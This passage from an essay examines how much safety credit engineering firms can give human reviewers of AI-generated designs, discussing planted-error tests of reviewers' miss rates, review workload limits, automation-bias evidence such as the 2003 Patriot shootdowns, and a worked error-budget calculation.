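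A firm can also plant errors in the designs it sends for review and count how many the reviewers catch, which is the most direct way to learn its own miss rate. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind. The firm can calculate an upper limit on the miss rate in the same way as the limit on the pass rate after five failed brackets. If each planted error is an independent test, catching 29 in a row shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, and catching 299 in a row shows that it is below 1%. If reviewers miss two out of 20, their miss rate could still be as high as 28%. These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones.

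Somebody has to prepare the planted errors, keep a list of them and remove each one before release, because a forgotten one would become a real fault. The tests also take up review time, and engineers may resent them. Airports already test their screeners this way, but there seem to be no published results from design offices.

Stein suggests that firms also track how often reviewers modify or dispute the AI's recommendations, since a falling rate may mean that people have stopped checking. A falling rate may equally mean that the AI has improved. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors and the share of designs that are wrong falls from 5% to 2%, the share of all designs rejected falls from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though the reviewer is checking as well as before. Results from planted errors would distinguish the two explanations.

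Limiting the number of designs each engineer reviews gives more time for each one, but it works only if the remaining designs wait for review. Suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 recommendations contain errors, and its engineers have time either to look quickly at all of them and miss 60% of the errors, or to review half of them properly and miss 30% of the errors in that half. With the quick look, the firm releases 12 errors. If it reviews half properly and releases the rest unchecked, it can expect to release 13 (three from the reviewed half and ten from the other). If it holds the rest back, it can expect to release only three, but half of the recommendations are still waiting for review.

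A limit causes that delay, and managers who bought the software to save time may not accept it. The evidence in favour of limits is indirect. In one experiment, people relied more on AI when they had less time to decide, and written comments became rarer at the software company whose output grew faster than its number of reviewers. Neither finding shows how many designs an engineer can review in a week before the miss rate rises.

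### How much credit should human review get?

Engineers who argue that a design process is safe often attribute part of the reduction in risk to human review, which is called taking credit for the review. In the example, a reviewer who misses 30% of the errors reduces their number from 20 to 6, so the firm could take credit for removing 70% of them. If the firm took no credit for the review, the reviewer would still look at every design, but the firm would have to show that its other safeguards were sufficient on their own.

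Many practising engineers think review by a trained, accountable professional is adequate. Engineers at the firm IMEG argue in Consulting-Specifying Engineer that their discipline is built on rigour, verification and accountability. For one manufacturer, their software evaluated hundreds of combinations of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. The engineers narrowed these to five for the client, and the final choice also depended on reliability, the client's finances and what the facility managers knew about the plant. The firm's chatbot answers only from material that senior engineers maintain and review.

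There are good arguments for relying on human review. A professional who knows the project may be the only safeguard against an incorrect load in the design brief, and laboratory tasks don't test that ability. Nobody required engineers to measure how many errors they missed before they reviewed one another's hand calculations, and most of the resulting structures are still standing. An engineer can also refuse to sign off on a design, whereas a program can only apply the rules somebody wrote for it.

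But the safety record of structures reflects careful designers, generous safety factors and physical tests as well as review, so it does not show how many errors reviewers catch, or whether they will catch as many when software produces the designs. The IMEG engineers report fewer coordination gaps and less rework, but give no figures. They also use their chatbot to highlight mismatches between drawings and equipment schedules. The highlighting probably helps, but engineers who get used to it may stop looking at the parts that are not highlighted, which would lead to omission errors.

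The opposing view is that review should receive no safety credit until someone has measured its miss rate. Tan and Stein both offer support for this view, though neither goes quite that far. Tan's formula for automatic checks has no equivalent for human acceptance, because nothing in the arrangement limits the error rate among the designs a person accepts. Stein thinks the important question for safety review is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

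The professionals in Stein's examples often did not. In a study of clinicians who diagnosed written cases, accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased AI made no significant difference. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system accepted false classifications of two friendly aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. A later analysis blamed training that put too little emphasis on independently verifying the system's classifications. The Patriot case is evidence that training and responsibility can fail, but it can't tell us how often they fail in a design office, because missile crews have far less time than design reviewers.

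Giving reviewers no credit for catching errors also has problems. Reviewers whose miss rate has not been measured may still catch some errors, as even the worst-performing students in the spacecraft experiments did. A firm that gives its reviewers no credit may decide it can do without them, and would then lose the people most likely to question the brief. A small consultancy might need years to plant 29 errors to measure its reviewers' miss rate. The measurement can also mislead, because people may do better in a test than at work, as the radiologists did.

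When a part's failure would only be a nuisance, a competent engineer's review and a rough hand estimate are a proportionate safeguard, and measuring how often the review misses errors would take more effort than it is worth. The case for giving the review no credit in the safety argument is much stronger when a failure could kill people and that argument depends on a particular number.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 designs are wrong before checking, and a firm can tolerate only one. If it doesn't count on human reviewers to catch any errors, its automatic checks have to catch 95% of them. If it assumes that reviewers miss 30% of the errors they see, it can accept automatic checks that catch only 83%, because reviewers should reduce the remaining 3.3 errors to one. But if the errors that get past the software are also hard for people to spot, and reviewers miss 70% of them, 2.3 wrong designs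 will go into service, more than twice as many as the firm can tolerate. To rely on reviewers safely, the firm would have to measure how often they catch the errors that its automatic checks miss.
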